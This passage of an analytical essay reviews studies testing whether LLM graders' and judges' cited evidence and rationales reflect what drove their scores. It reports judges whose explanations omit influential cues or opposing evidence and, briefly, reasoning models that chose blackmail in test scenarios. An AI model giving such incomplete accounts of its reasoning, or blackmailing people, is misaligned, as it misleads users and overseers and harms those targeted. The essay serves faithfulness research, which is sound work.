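Deleting a passage also shortens the text, so a grader that favours long answers will lower its score whatever the passage contained. Deletion can make the remaining text incoherent, too. For example, "This shows that lanes save lives" makes little sense without the sentence before it. Bueno and colleagues suspect that broken dialogue hurts LLMs more than small models because LLMs learn from coherent text.

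Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and argue that removal tests don't suit LLMs at all. An LLM's output can vary between identical runs, and removing a comma can change it. Odd-looking input can make the model refuse to answer. The model may also ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training.

Most of these objections call for better controls and don't seem to be reasons to abandon deletion. Scoring the same text repeatedly shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Deleting random passages of equal length controls for the shorter text and for some of the damage to coherence, but not all of it, because cited sentences are often central ones that the rest of the text refers back to.

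Another control comes from research on predicting legal judgments. *PROSE* (2026) tests models on several versions of each criminal case. One version removes non-essential facts but keeps enough to support the charge, while another keeps some facts related to the charge but leaves out the decisive ones. Both are shorter than the original, but only the second should change the verdict. A model that drops the charge for both versions may be reacting to the length of the description. The equivalent for the bicycle-lane essay would be a version with less filler and all of its evidence.

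Replacing a passage is often better than deleting it. The Mill Street sentence could become "After Mill Street got its lane, people there said that the road felt much safer," which also has fifteen words. The essay then keeps its length and flow and loses only the figures. If the score drops from 4 to 3, the grader was responding to the specific evidence.

### Verdicts that survive without the evidence

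Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used replacement on a larger scale. They gave LLM judges 300 real claims, each with a packet of usually eight passages. Each packet mixed the evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected for the claim with passages written for other claims on related topics. The judge could answer that the claim was supported or refuted, that the evidence conflicted, or that there was not enough information. In a second run, the researchers replaced the annotators' evidence with more passages from other claims, keeping the packet the same size.

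The right response to the second packet is normally that there is not enough information. The two judges, Qwen 3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, mostly gave that response.

| | 9B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided with the annotated evidence | 203 | 146 |
| Claims decided without it | 43 | 21 |
| Of those, same verdict as with the evidence | 33 | 17 |
| Of those, verdict matches the dataset's label | 27 | 17 |

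In the run with full evidence, a judge could have quoted an annotated passage beside any of the 33 and 17 repeated verdicts, and the quotation might have been accurate and relevant. But the judge reached the same verdict without the passage, so the passage wasn't necessary. The obvious explanation is prior knowledge. Professional fact-checkers had already reviewed these public claims, which may have appeared in the models' training data.

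Pavlíček and colleagues are careful not to claim this, because some of the replacement passages may have had a real bearing on the claim. Models can also find a bearing where there is none. The study also tested a procedure in which two prompts propose quotations and a third audits them. With the annotated evidence withheld, the 9B model in this procedure declared refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Its evidence was a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, but the passage had only the number in common with the claim. (As a plain judge, the same model declined to decide.)

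The table is still fairly encouraging. Only 33 of the 9B judge's 203 verdicts, about one in six, stayed the same when the annotated evidence was replaced, and about one in nine did for the 27B judge. Some of the changes must be noise, since even reordering the passages and taking a majority of five readings changed whether the 9B judge was right on 8% of the claims. But noise of that size can't account for so many changes, so most of the verdicts did depend on the evidence in the packet. The test can't show whether they depended on the particular passages a judge would cite, because the researchers replaced all the annotated evidence at once.

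The 27B judge also decided less often when it had the full evidence, so its lower count doesn't mean that larger models rely less on prior knowledge. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises earlier work on question answering in which large models tended to answer rather than abstain when the context was insufficient.

Prior knowledge makes any deletion test harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues list it among their objections, but they also accept that its influence can be a finding. If an explanation credits certain words and the prediction stays the same without them, the explanation may well be wrong about what the prediction was based on. That seems right for a grader of factual answers, provided the experimenter has first ruled out redundancy. Prior knowledge matters less with new essays, but a grader may habitually give middling scores, and those would also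 stay the same after almost any sentence was deleted.

### Changing a concept instead of a sentence

Graders often justify a score by naming a feature that no single sentence contains, such as the text's use of specific evidence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for such explanations, which compares the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that had a measurable influence.

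Another LLM first lists the concepts in a question, for example a patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment. It then rewrites the question so that one concept changes or disappears and the rest stays the same. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. For a question x and a concept C, this gives two numbers:

causal effect = average over edits of D( P(answer | x with C edited) ‖ P(answer | x) )

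implied effect = share of explanations that present C as an influence

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is high when the explanations mention influential concepts often and the others rarely. Each question has only a few concepts, so the researchers estimate the correlation with a statistical model that pools information across questions.

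One medical question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations almost always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had causal effects of 0.07 and 0.10. They never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept, 0.32.

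Another question, from a set designed to bring out social bias, describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and its explanations gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had contributed to its caution, probably through safety training, but this reason was missing from its explanations.

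On 30 questions of each type, the scores were as follows, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored best on both, but the uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on the social-bias questions, 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found the opposite trend with a different family of edits, as all its measures of faithfulness improved with model size and with performance on the task. Neither result is a good reason to assume that a current grader's explanations are better or worse than those of its predecessors.

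There is also some evidence that models have some information about their own criteria. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation helps to predict what the model will do on a slightly different input. It helped more than other models' explanations of the same behaviour, even when those models were stronger. An explanation can therefore carry information about a decision and still omit one of its main causes, as in the cheerleading case.

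Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) provide half of such a test for essays in *Beyond Agreement*. They made eight kinds of edit to English learners' essays, each aimed at something that scoring rubrics mention. They corrected or introduced errors, made the language simpler or more complex, and shuffled the sentences. Shuffling avoids the problem of shortened text because it keeps every word. Trained BERT-type graders responded to errors and complexity but had trouble detecting shuffled sentences. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 responded to all three. The researchers also compared the feedback on original and edited essays by hand and found that the LLMs' comments could reflect the edits.

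The remaining step would be to compare the two for each essay. If a grader keeps praising an essay's organization but gives it the same score after shuffling, the praise is not a reason for the score. This test works only if each edit changes a single feature, which is hard to do with essays. For example, a more complex vocabulary may also make an essay sound better informed. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

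### Do human graders do any better?

A teacher may also decide on a mark from an overall impression and then look for sentences to justify it. If teachers' citations fail the deletion test too, holding AI graders to a higher standard without saying so would be odd.

Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) appear to answer this question in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*. They analysed 400 grading records in which ten tutors marked narrative essays by secondary-school students on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and linked passages to the criteria as evidence. The researchers rebuilt each score from its recorded justification, then tested how it changed when parts of the justification were removed. They report that removing criteria changed the rebuilt score a good deal, while removing the cited passages had minimal impact. They suggest that these passages may be mainly post-hoc justifications.

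The formula produces this result by itself. For a criterion with n cited spans, the rebuilt score uses

p = (1/n) × sum over the n spans of (marks for the criterion ÷ maximum marks for the criterion)

Every span adds the same value to the sum, because the value depends only on the criterion. One tutor cited four spans for the characters in an essay and gave a third of the available marks. The formula gives (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.33) ÷ 4 = 0.33. With three of the spans removed, it gives 0.33 ÷ 1, which is still 0.33. However faithful the tutor is, the result changes only when the last span is removed, because the researchers define p as zero when there are no spans.

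The comparison between criteria has a similar flaw. Removing description, theme or characters lowered the rebuilt score by about 25% on average, while removing the opening, ending or plot lowered it by less than 1%. But the researchers had sorted the criteria into these two groups using the same measure on the same records. The removals they report in detail take out whole criteria, not single spans. The tutors' actual marks stayed fixed throughout, which Talsania and colleagues list as a limitation, so the study can't show what caused those marks.

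Some of its simpler findings hold up. The number of spans that a tutor cited for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores, and differences between tutors accounted for about 7%. Neither figure shows whether the cited passages mattered. The paper also cites a well-known 1977 psychology article in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't report accurately what drove their judgments. That is a good reason to suspect that human graders rationalize too, but it doesn't show how often they do.

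A proper comparison with human graders would have some tutors mark the original essay and others mark a version with a cited sentence replaced. The same tutor couldn't mark both, because anyone who has just read about the injuries on Mill Street will remember them. The experiment would also need many tutors, since some mark more harshly than others. An AI grader can mark both versions fifty times with no memory of the earlier runs, so its citations are much easier to test than a tutor's.

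## Editing the grader's written evidence and scoring again

An experimenter can measure how much a grader's written evidence affects its score by stopping the model just before it states the score, editing its list of evidence and letting it continue. A human tutor would probably notice if someone changed their marking notes, but a language model works only from the text in its input.

The method comes from research on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning, had the model write the rest, and checked how this affected the answer.

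### Changing a list of errors

Terentowicz and colleagues published the main test on graders in October 2025. Their graders listed up to eight faults of one kind, such as incoherence, and rated the severity of each from 1 (a small imperfection) to 5 (a fault that makes the text unusable). The graders then chose an overall score from five levels between "Unacceptable" and "Excellent".

The graders were three open models: Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B. They judged news summaries from two datasets, QAGS and SummEval, and short stories from a third, HANNA. The researchers left out texts in which a grader had found no errors, because there was no list to edit. They made five kinds of edit:

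- They raised or lowered the severity numbers by one or two points.
- They had a language model rewrite the comments to sound milder or harsher.
- They changed the numbers and the comments together.
- They deleted errors from the list, or added invented ones with a random passage and a random severity.
- They added one critical error that covered the whole text, with severity 5 and the comment "This error completely compromises the quality of this text on the selected aspect".

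The table shows the percentage of scores that changed after edits to severity, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. The lowest and highest of the nine percentages are in brackets.

| Edit to the listed errors | Numbers only | Comments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level milder | 17 (12–27) | 34 (18–50) | 52 (36–81) |
| One level harsher | 23 (13–34) | 21 (6–37) | 41 (25–62) |
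| Two levels milder | 31 (21–48) | 39 (19–59) | 66 (43–93) |
| Two levels harsher | 43 (21–68) | 28 (8–60) | 56 (26–79) |

The lists had some influence, since the strongest edits changed more than half of the scores. But raising a severity from 3 to 4 usually would not have lowered the score.

Terentowicz and colleagues also conclude that the graders responded more to the wording of the comments than to the severity numbers. That holds for milder edits, where new wording changed up to twice as many scores as new numbers, and for Nemotron in eleven of twelve comparisons. But Gemma and Qwen mostly responded more to the numbers when the edits were harsher. These comparisons count only how many scores changed, so the wording may still have had the larger effect on how much they changed.

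Deleting errors had a moderate effect. In the one case the researchers plot in detail, Nemotron's checks of factual consistency in SummEval, only 32–37% of scores changed when they deleted all but one error from lists of two to four. Adding the critical error also had less effect than its wording would suggest. Depending on the model, 56–81% of story scores and 29–76% of summary scores stayed the same.

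Some scores moved the wrong way. Deleting errors lowered the score in about 1–3% of cases, and in up to 18% for some combinations of model and criterion. In the case plotted in detail, making every error one level milder lowered about 10% of the top scores, but these returned to the top when the errors were made milder still. The study doesn't report how often scores changed when the grader rescored an unedited list. Ordinary variation could explain the 1–3%, but 18% would be a lot of noise for a five-level scale.

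Other results could occur even if the graders did base their scores on the listed errors. On stories, making Nemotron's errors two levels milder in both numbers and comments changed 93% of scores, while making them more severe changed only 26%. This could be because most of the stories already had low scores and little room to fall. In the plotted case, 74% of the texts that had scored 4 out of 5 never reached 5, however mild their errors became. A possible reason is that the lists still contained errors, and the prompt had told the grader to give "Excellent" to texts without any. But more than 90% of the texts that already had the top score kept it when their listed errors became more severe, which is harder to explain if the graders relied on those errors.

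Rewriting the comments to be harsher also changed the kind of error they described. In one example, Gemma judged the coherence of a story about a girl who seeks a healer for her sick mother. It listed four errors, including an abrupt jump from a fire to the pot on it, and scored the story "Fair". The harsher comments described the same sentences as factually inconsistent, and one cited what "the article" stated, although there was no article. This was probably because all the sample comments in the rewriting prompt were about factual consistency in summaries. Gemma lowered the score to "Poor", but it was now responding to comments that differed in content as well as severity.

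### Checklists with one right total

Nobody can say exactly how much an overall score should fall when one error goes from severity 3 to 4. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which the written list fully determines the result. One task was to grade 1,233 answers to college chemistry questions. The grader marked six to eight statements about each answer True or False, and the grade was the number marked True.

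In one case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight statements True and gave a 7. The researchers switched one statement to False and left the student's answer unchanged, and the model gave a 6. In another case, the same model marked four statements True but gave a 6. When it received the correct checklist, with two statements marked True, it gave a 2.

A grader can fail to follow even its own unedited list, as the second case shows, so the researchers measured consistency before and after editing. They tested twelve open models with up to 235 billion parameters and switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it. They also ran a fact-checking task in which the model answered yes-or-no questions about a claim and then judged whether the claim was supported or refuted. The table gives the percentage of results that matched the list.

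| Grader | Chemistry, own list | Chemistry, edited list | Fact-checking, own list | Fact-checking, edited list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve models | 63 | 58 | 70 | 55 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83 | 83 | 45 | 12 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85 | 86 | 85 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 77 | 81 | 74 |

Somov and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the share of cases in which a model was consistent both before and after the edit. On chemistry, Qwen3 235B was consistent in 83% of cases before the edit and in 70% both before and after, and they count this drop as a sign of unfaithfulness. Random miscounting would produce nearly the same drop, because a model that miscounts 17% of lists, edited or not, gets both right in 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of cases. On chemistry, then, the larger models followed an edited checklist about as well as their own. Qwen3 235B was unfaithful in fact-checking, where it rarely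 changed its verdict to fit the edited answers.

The researchers' explanation for the difference seems largely right. Without any checklist, the models got 82% of the fact-checking verdicts right on average but only 27% of the chemistry grades. They needed the checklist to grade chemistry but could judge a claim directly from the material in front of them. Scoring an essay for overall quality is probably closer to the fact-checking task, because a grader can form an impression without a checklist.

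Models more often changed their scores to match an edit when it put a mistake into a correct list than when it corrected a wrong one. A teacher who fixes a mistake in a checklist may therefore find that the grade doesn't change to match.

Most of the inconsistency disappeared when a program calculated the result from the checklist. Some of it must therefore have been bad arithmetic, but the program also prevented the model from overruling the checklist, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

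### Judges that rule against evidence they listed

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had more recent judges check real claims against evidence that the dataset's annotators had collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient, or was conflicting. The prompt included an instruction to prefer "conflicting" when the evidence pointed both ways, along with three examples. The judges still often returned "supports" or "refutes" for the 150 claims that the dataset labeled "conflicting".

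In one version of the task, the judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim. In a new session, it received the claim, the evidence and its list, and gave a verdict. For each one-sided verdict on a "conflicting" claim, Xu then checked whether the judge's list had included evidence for the other side.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts without a list | One-sided verdicts with a list | Of those with a list, opposing items listed |
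|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 18% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 22% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 39% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 22% | 25% | 13 of 37 |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had listed opposing evidence in about two thirds of these cases, typically two items. A reader who saw only the verdict and a supporting quotation would not know this.

The lists were of some use, because three of the four judges gave fewer one-sided verdicts when they had one. GPT-5.6 Terra improved partly because it became more willing to answer "conflicting" in general. It gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but also wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. Xu did not alter individual items in the lists, so the experiment can't show how much any one item affected the verdicts.

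A judge might give a one-sided verdict because it overlooked the conflict. To check this, Xu ran a separate recognition test. In a fresh session, each judge saw the claim and evidence again, with no mention of verdicts, and had to say whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. It had to quote a passage for each. Xu set three conditions in advance for trusting a judge's answers:

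- The judge must recognise the conflict in at least 70% of the conflicting claims that it had itself called conflicting.
- It must report a conflict in fewer than 50% of the one-sided claims that it had judged correctly.
- It must report a conflict clearly more often for its mistaken one-sided verdicts than for its correct ones.

GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met all three conditions. The other two judges recognised only 56% and 54% of the conflicts they had themselves reported, so Xu drew no conclusion about them. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a mistaken one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When the one-sided verdict was correct, GPT-5.6 Terra reported a conflict in only 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in only 12%.

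These two judges could therefore usually find and quote the evidence against their own verdict. As Xu acknowledges, asking a judge about conflict draws its attention to it, so the test doesn't show that the judge took the conflict into account when it gave the verdict.

### Why the verdict token reveals little

A second query might seem unnecessary, since the decision would already appear to have been close if "conflicting" had been almost as probable as "refutes" when the judge wrote its verdict.

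Xu tried this with gpt-oss-120b, but the chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998 across 279 responses, which left almost nothing to measure. In all 57 cases where the model wrongly gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting claims, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely tokens. The output format required one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and Xu concludes that the verdict token only repeats a decision already made in that reasoning.

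The probabilities show that the decision came before the verdict token, but not when or why. They would look the same if the model had reached "refutes" before writing the prose and then generated prose to support it, so they don't establish that writing the prose produced the decision.

Other judges show a milder version of the same pattern. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges often concentrate their probability on fewer scores when they write out their reasoning first. The format used by Terentowicz and colleagues may be less affected because the overall score comes directly after the list of errors, before any explanation of the score. The token probabilities might therefore reveal small shifts that don't change the printed score.

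A verdict read before any reasoning can depend heavily on the order of the responses, as *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found with judges that compared two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not start with a verdict on 12–49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a verdict from the first token in these cases, it mostly favored whichever response came first in the prompt. Swapping the two responses changed 90% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts the judges gave after writing.

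Even a verdict that forms early can depend on the written reasons. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) examines fact-checking by LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in a whole answer over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Its verdict usually settled within the first few rounds, yet depended strongly on how good the justification was. The researchers also reversed the usual edit by holding a wrong verdict in place and having the model fill in the reasons. In 44% of cases, it wrote reasons that contradicted that verdict and supported the right answer.

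### The grader can still read the text

A grader can still base its score directly on the essay's text after its evidence list is edited. A grader that rereads the Mill Street sentence in the bicycle-lane essay has good reason to keep the score at 4, however its list was changed.

A better experiment alters the essay and the list separately, then together. In this invented example, a sentence without figures replaces the Mill Street sentence in the altered essay.

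| What the experimenter alters | Grader that relies on the essay | Grader that relies on its list | Grader that relies on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The list | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| The Mill Street sentence | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

A test that changes only the evidence list can't distinguish a grader that relies on the essay but not the list from one that relies on neither. Terentowicz, Somov and Xu all left the graded material unchanged, so their results don't show that the cited passages were irrelevant.

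It isn't obvious that a good grader should follow an altered list. The critical error in the first study was a statement that a text was ruined, with no explanation of how. A grader that marked down a good story on that basis would be easy to mislead, but the test would count it as more faithful. Somov and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity by telling the models that the checklist might have been altered and should take priority. With the strongest version of this instruction, the share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B was consistent both before and after editing rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

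### Overruling evidence can be legitimate

A judge that lists two points against a claim and then accepts the claim may have found them weak. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes it for healthy people, but one passage raises a concern about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. An earlier panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. The dataset label is "conflicting", but many careful readers would agree with the panel.

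The labels are uncertain. Xu had two people review 20 of the claims, and they chose the same category for only 10. One judged that three claims had conflicting evidence and the other judged that two did, but they didn't pick any of the same claims. Xu therefore treats all the error rates as relative to the dataset.

This weakens the case against the judges but doesn't refute it. They were explicitly told not to reduce mixed evidence to a one-sided verdict, and in the recognition test the two more reliable judges called the evidence on both sides material. But a judge can disobey that instruction without giving false reasons. Its rationale may be fully faithful if it mentions the opposing evidence and explains why it carried less weight, but if it omits that evidence, the reader can't tell that the judge weighed the two sides.

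### Edits that look foreign, and edits that work too well

A model may also give little weight to text it would not have written itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in reasoning models, using scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences into the model's reasoning that should have discouraged these actions, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. Sentences written by people, by other models, or by the same model in another context had almost no effect on the final decision.

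The researchers then ran the model repeatedly from the same point and picked sentences with the intended meaning from its output. These sentences had much larger effects than the handwritten ones and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding reasoning, and the model's later text either didn't reflect them or soon overrode them.

Comments about a nonexistent article in the middle of a story review may well fail in the same way. To avoid this, an experimenter could use only lists the grader wrote itself, having it write a hundred evidence lists for the same essay and comparing the scores that follow lists with and without the Mill Street sentence. The lists would differ in other ways too, so the comparison would need many of them.

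Models don't seem to be good at spotting edits, however. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning traces given to four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models detected changes only slightly more often than chance when the prompt warned of them, and no more often than chance when it didn't. Many failed to notice even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. They did better with irrelevant additions. When told that a step had been inserted, the models located an irrelevant one in 42.5–89.5% of cases on one set of questions, but they could rarely locate a paraphrased or deleted step. A vague critical error is probably easier to spot than a severity number changed from 3 to 4.

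This makes it unlikely that deliberate resistance to edits explains most of the weak effects. It doesn't resolve the concern raised by Macar and colleagues, because a model can give an odd sentence little weight even if it can't report that someone inserted it.

Edits may also exaggerate how much a model relies on its own text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B follow chains of made-up facts and write down each step. When they replaced a written step with a different one, the final answer changed to match in 88% of cases. When they left the words alone and replaced only the model's internal representation of the step, the answer changed to match in 77%. They suggest treating the results of text edits as upper bounds on this reliance. However, replacing the internal representation of the original fact worked in only 83% of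 cases, so part of the gap may come from the limits of the internal method.

The two biases probably apply to different tasks. When a model looks something up or adds up a checklist, it has to use the written steps and can easily copy a visible edit into its answer. When it makes a decision about blackmail, it can form a view from the situation itself and disregard a sentence that doesn't fit. Giving an essay or story an overall score is more like the blackmail decision, so editing the evidence list is more likely to understate the list's influence on those scores than to overstate it.

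## Adding irrelevant cues and checking whether graders admit their influence

The previous tests deleted or altered evidence that the grader had cited. An experimenter can also test for causes that the grader left out. The experimenter adds an irrelevant cue, such as "written by an expert", to texts the grader has already scored, leaves the texts themselves unchanged, and has the grader score them again. If the score changes by more than it does between identical runs, the cue caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether the rationale mentions the cue.

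The method comes from research on chain of thought. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that hints in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

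### Six judges and six kinds of label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the method to six LLM judges. Each judge read two texts, picked the better one and gave a brief reason. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. Below each pair, they added an invented label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" for one and a 1950 date for the other. They then swapped the labels and asked the judges again.

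The other labels described the source (a human, a human expert, an LLM or unknown) and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. For each kind of label, the researchers reported a verdict shift rate, which measures how much the labels changed the judge's choices, and a cue acknowledgment rate, the percentage of rationales that mention the label. The table shows some results for the date label.

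| Judge | Texts | Shift towards the "2025" text (points) | Rationales that mention the date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 37 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | Factual answers | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen3 235B | Stories | 29 | 5 |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when comparing factual answers but rarely or never when comparing stories, although the date affected their choices about as much in both tasks. So a judge that mentions a cue in one task may not mention it in another.

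Education had an even larger effect on Qwen's choices between stories, which shifted by 74 points towards the "educated" author, and 13% of its rationales mentioned education. The judges also preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as written by an LLM, but no more than 2% of any judge's rationales mentioned the source. Gender labels had little effect, and the rationales never mentioned them.

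The ethnicity results show that graders can mention a cue that has little or no effect on their choices. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales for factual answers, but its choices shifted by only 3 points. Gemma mentioned it in 25%, and its choices did not shift.

*The Silent Judge*, an earlier workshop paper by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, found the same general pattern for source and date labels with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

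### What the two rates measure

Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. Their tables, however, report a difference between two selection rates:

shift = P(picks text 1 | text 1 dated 2025, text 2 dated 1950) − P(picks text 1 | text 1 dated 1950, text 2 dated 2025)

This measure cancels out changes in opposite directions. If the label moved 20 verdicts towards the recent text and 5 towards the old one, the shift would be 15 points, although 25 verdicts had changed. The reported shift therefore gives only the minimum number of changed verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku must have changed its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories. A shift near zero, as for gender, rules out an overall preference, but the label may still have influenced individual verdicts.

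The acknowledgment rate is limited in a different way because it averages over all rationales, including those for pairs where the label didn't change the verdict. Of Qwen's 200 rationales for the dated factual answers, 114 (57%) mentioned the date and 86 did not. If the date changed the verdict on 32 pairs, those pairs account for 64 of the rationales. Anywhere from none to all of those 64 could have mentioned the date, so the 57% doesn't show how often Qwen mentioned the date when it affected the verdict.

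Low rates are more informative. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date, so it didn't mention it on the changed pairs either. Qwen mentioned education in 26 of 200 rationales (13%). At least 74 pairs changed, which makes at least 148 rationales, so even if every mention fell on a changed pair, Qwen mentioned education in at most 18% of those rationales.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by counting mentions only where the decision changed. It tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A mention counted only if the model cited the factor as a reason, so repeating a detail from the application was not enough. In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, Claude Sonnet 4 called the applicant's debt an insurmountable concern in one case and said creditworthiness outweighed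 it in the other. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

But the cue did not necessarily cause every changed decision. The researchers drew only one response to each version of an application, and the effect was only 3.7 points, so random variation may have produced many of the changes. A faithful rationale would not cite religion in those cases. Repeated runs on each version would help distinguish random changes from those the cue caused.

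### Why the label may go unmentioned

The instructions in the six-judge study gave the judges little opportunity to admit a cue's influence. The judges had to provide "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which encourages comments on the text. They also had to state their choice before the reason, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice.

Some of these labels are also arguably relevant. A judge that can't check a scientific answer might reasonably give a higher score to one dated 2025 than to one dated 1950, though favoring a story because of its date is harder to defend. Even when using the date is defensible, a rationale that doesn't mention it is incomplete.

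Judges seem more willing to mention a cue that looks like a merit. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, whereas their "refinement-aware" bias remained implicit. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examined rationales from judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When these judges preferred an answer with citations, they described it as better supported or easier to verify. But they also sometimes mentioned the citations when they declared a tie, so a judge can notice a cue without using it.

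The results also depend on where the experimenter looks for an acknowledgment. Young gave hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models and counted only cases in which the hint changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The models were answering multiple-choice questions rather than grading, but a grader's printed rationale could likewise omit a cue that appears in its hidden reasoning.

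Keyword searches have their own problems. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports no mention of a cue in 4,560 reasoning traces from a judge. But the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which are ordinary words in discussions of harmful requests. Most of the traces concern such requests, so a count of exactly zero is surprising and casts doubt on the search. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) studies the model's activations instead, so it doesn't depend on finding an admission in the text.

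### Newer judges

The models that Marioriyad and colleagues tested are now old, but newer judges also respond to cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that an authority cue changed 32 more of GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. The figure was 12 for the much older GPT-4o and 9 to 14 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ten judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's, regardless of who had produced it. Tapwal and colleagues ran related label tests on small open models.

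A previous score can also act as a cue. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a "prior score", which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 0.41. The judges weren't told that the number was random, so giving it some weight was not absurd. But a user who wanted an independent second opinion would still need to know that the prior score had influenced the judge.

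When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to go through each criterion with evidence before scoring one of the texts, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Writing out the evidence first therefore did not prevent the drop, at least for that model and text. The study did not check whether the rationales mentioned the earlier score.

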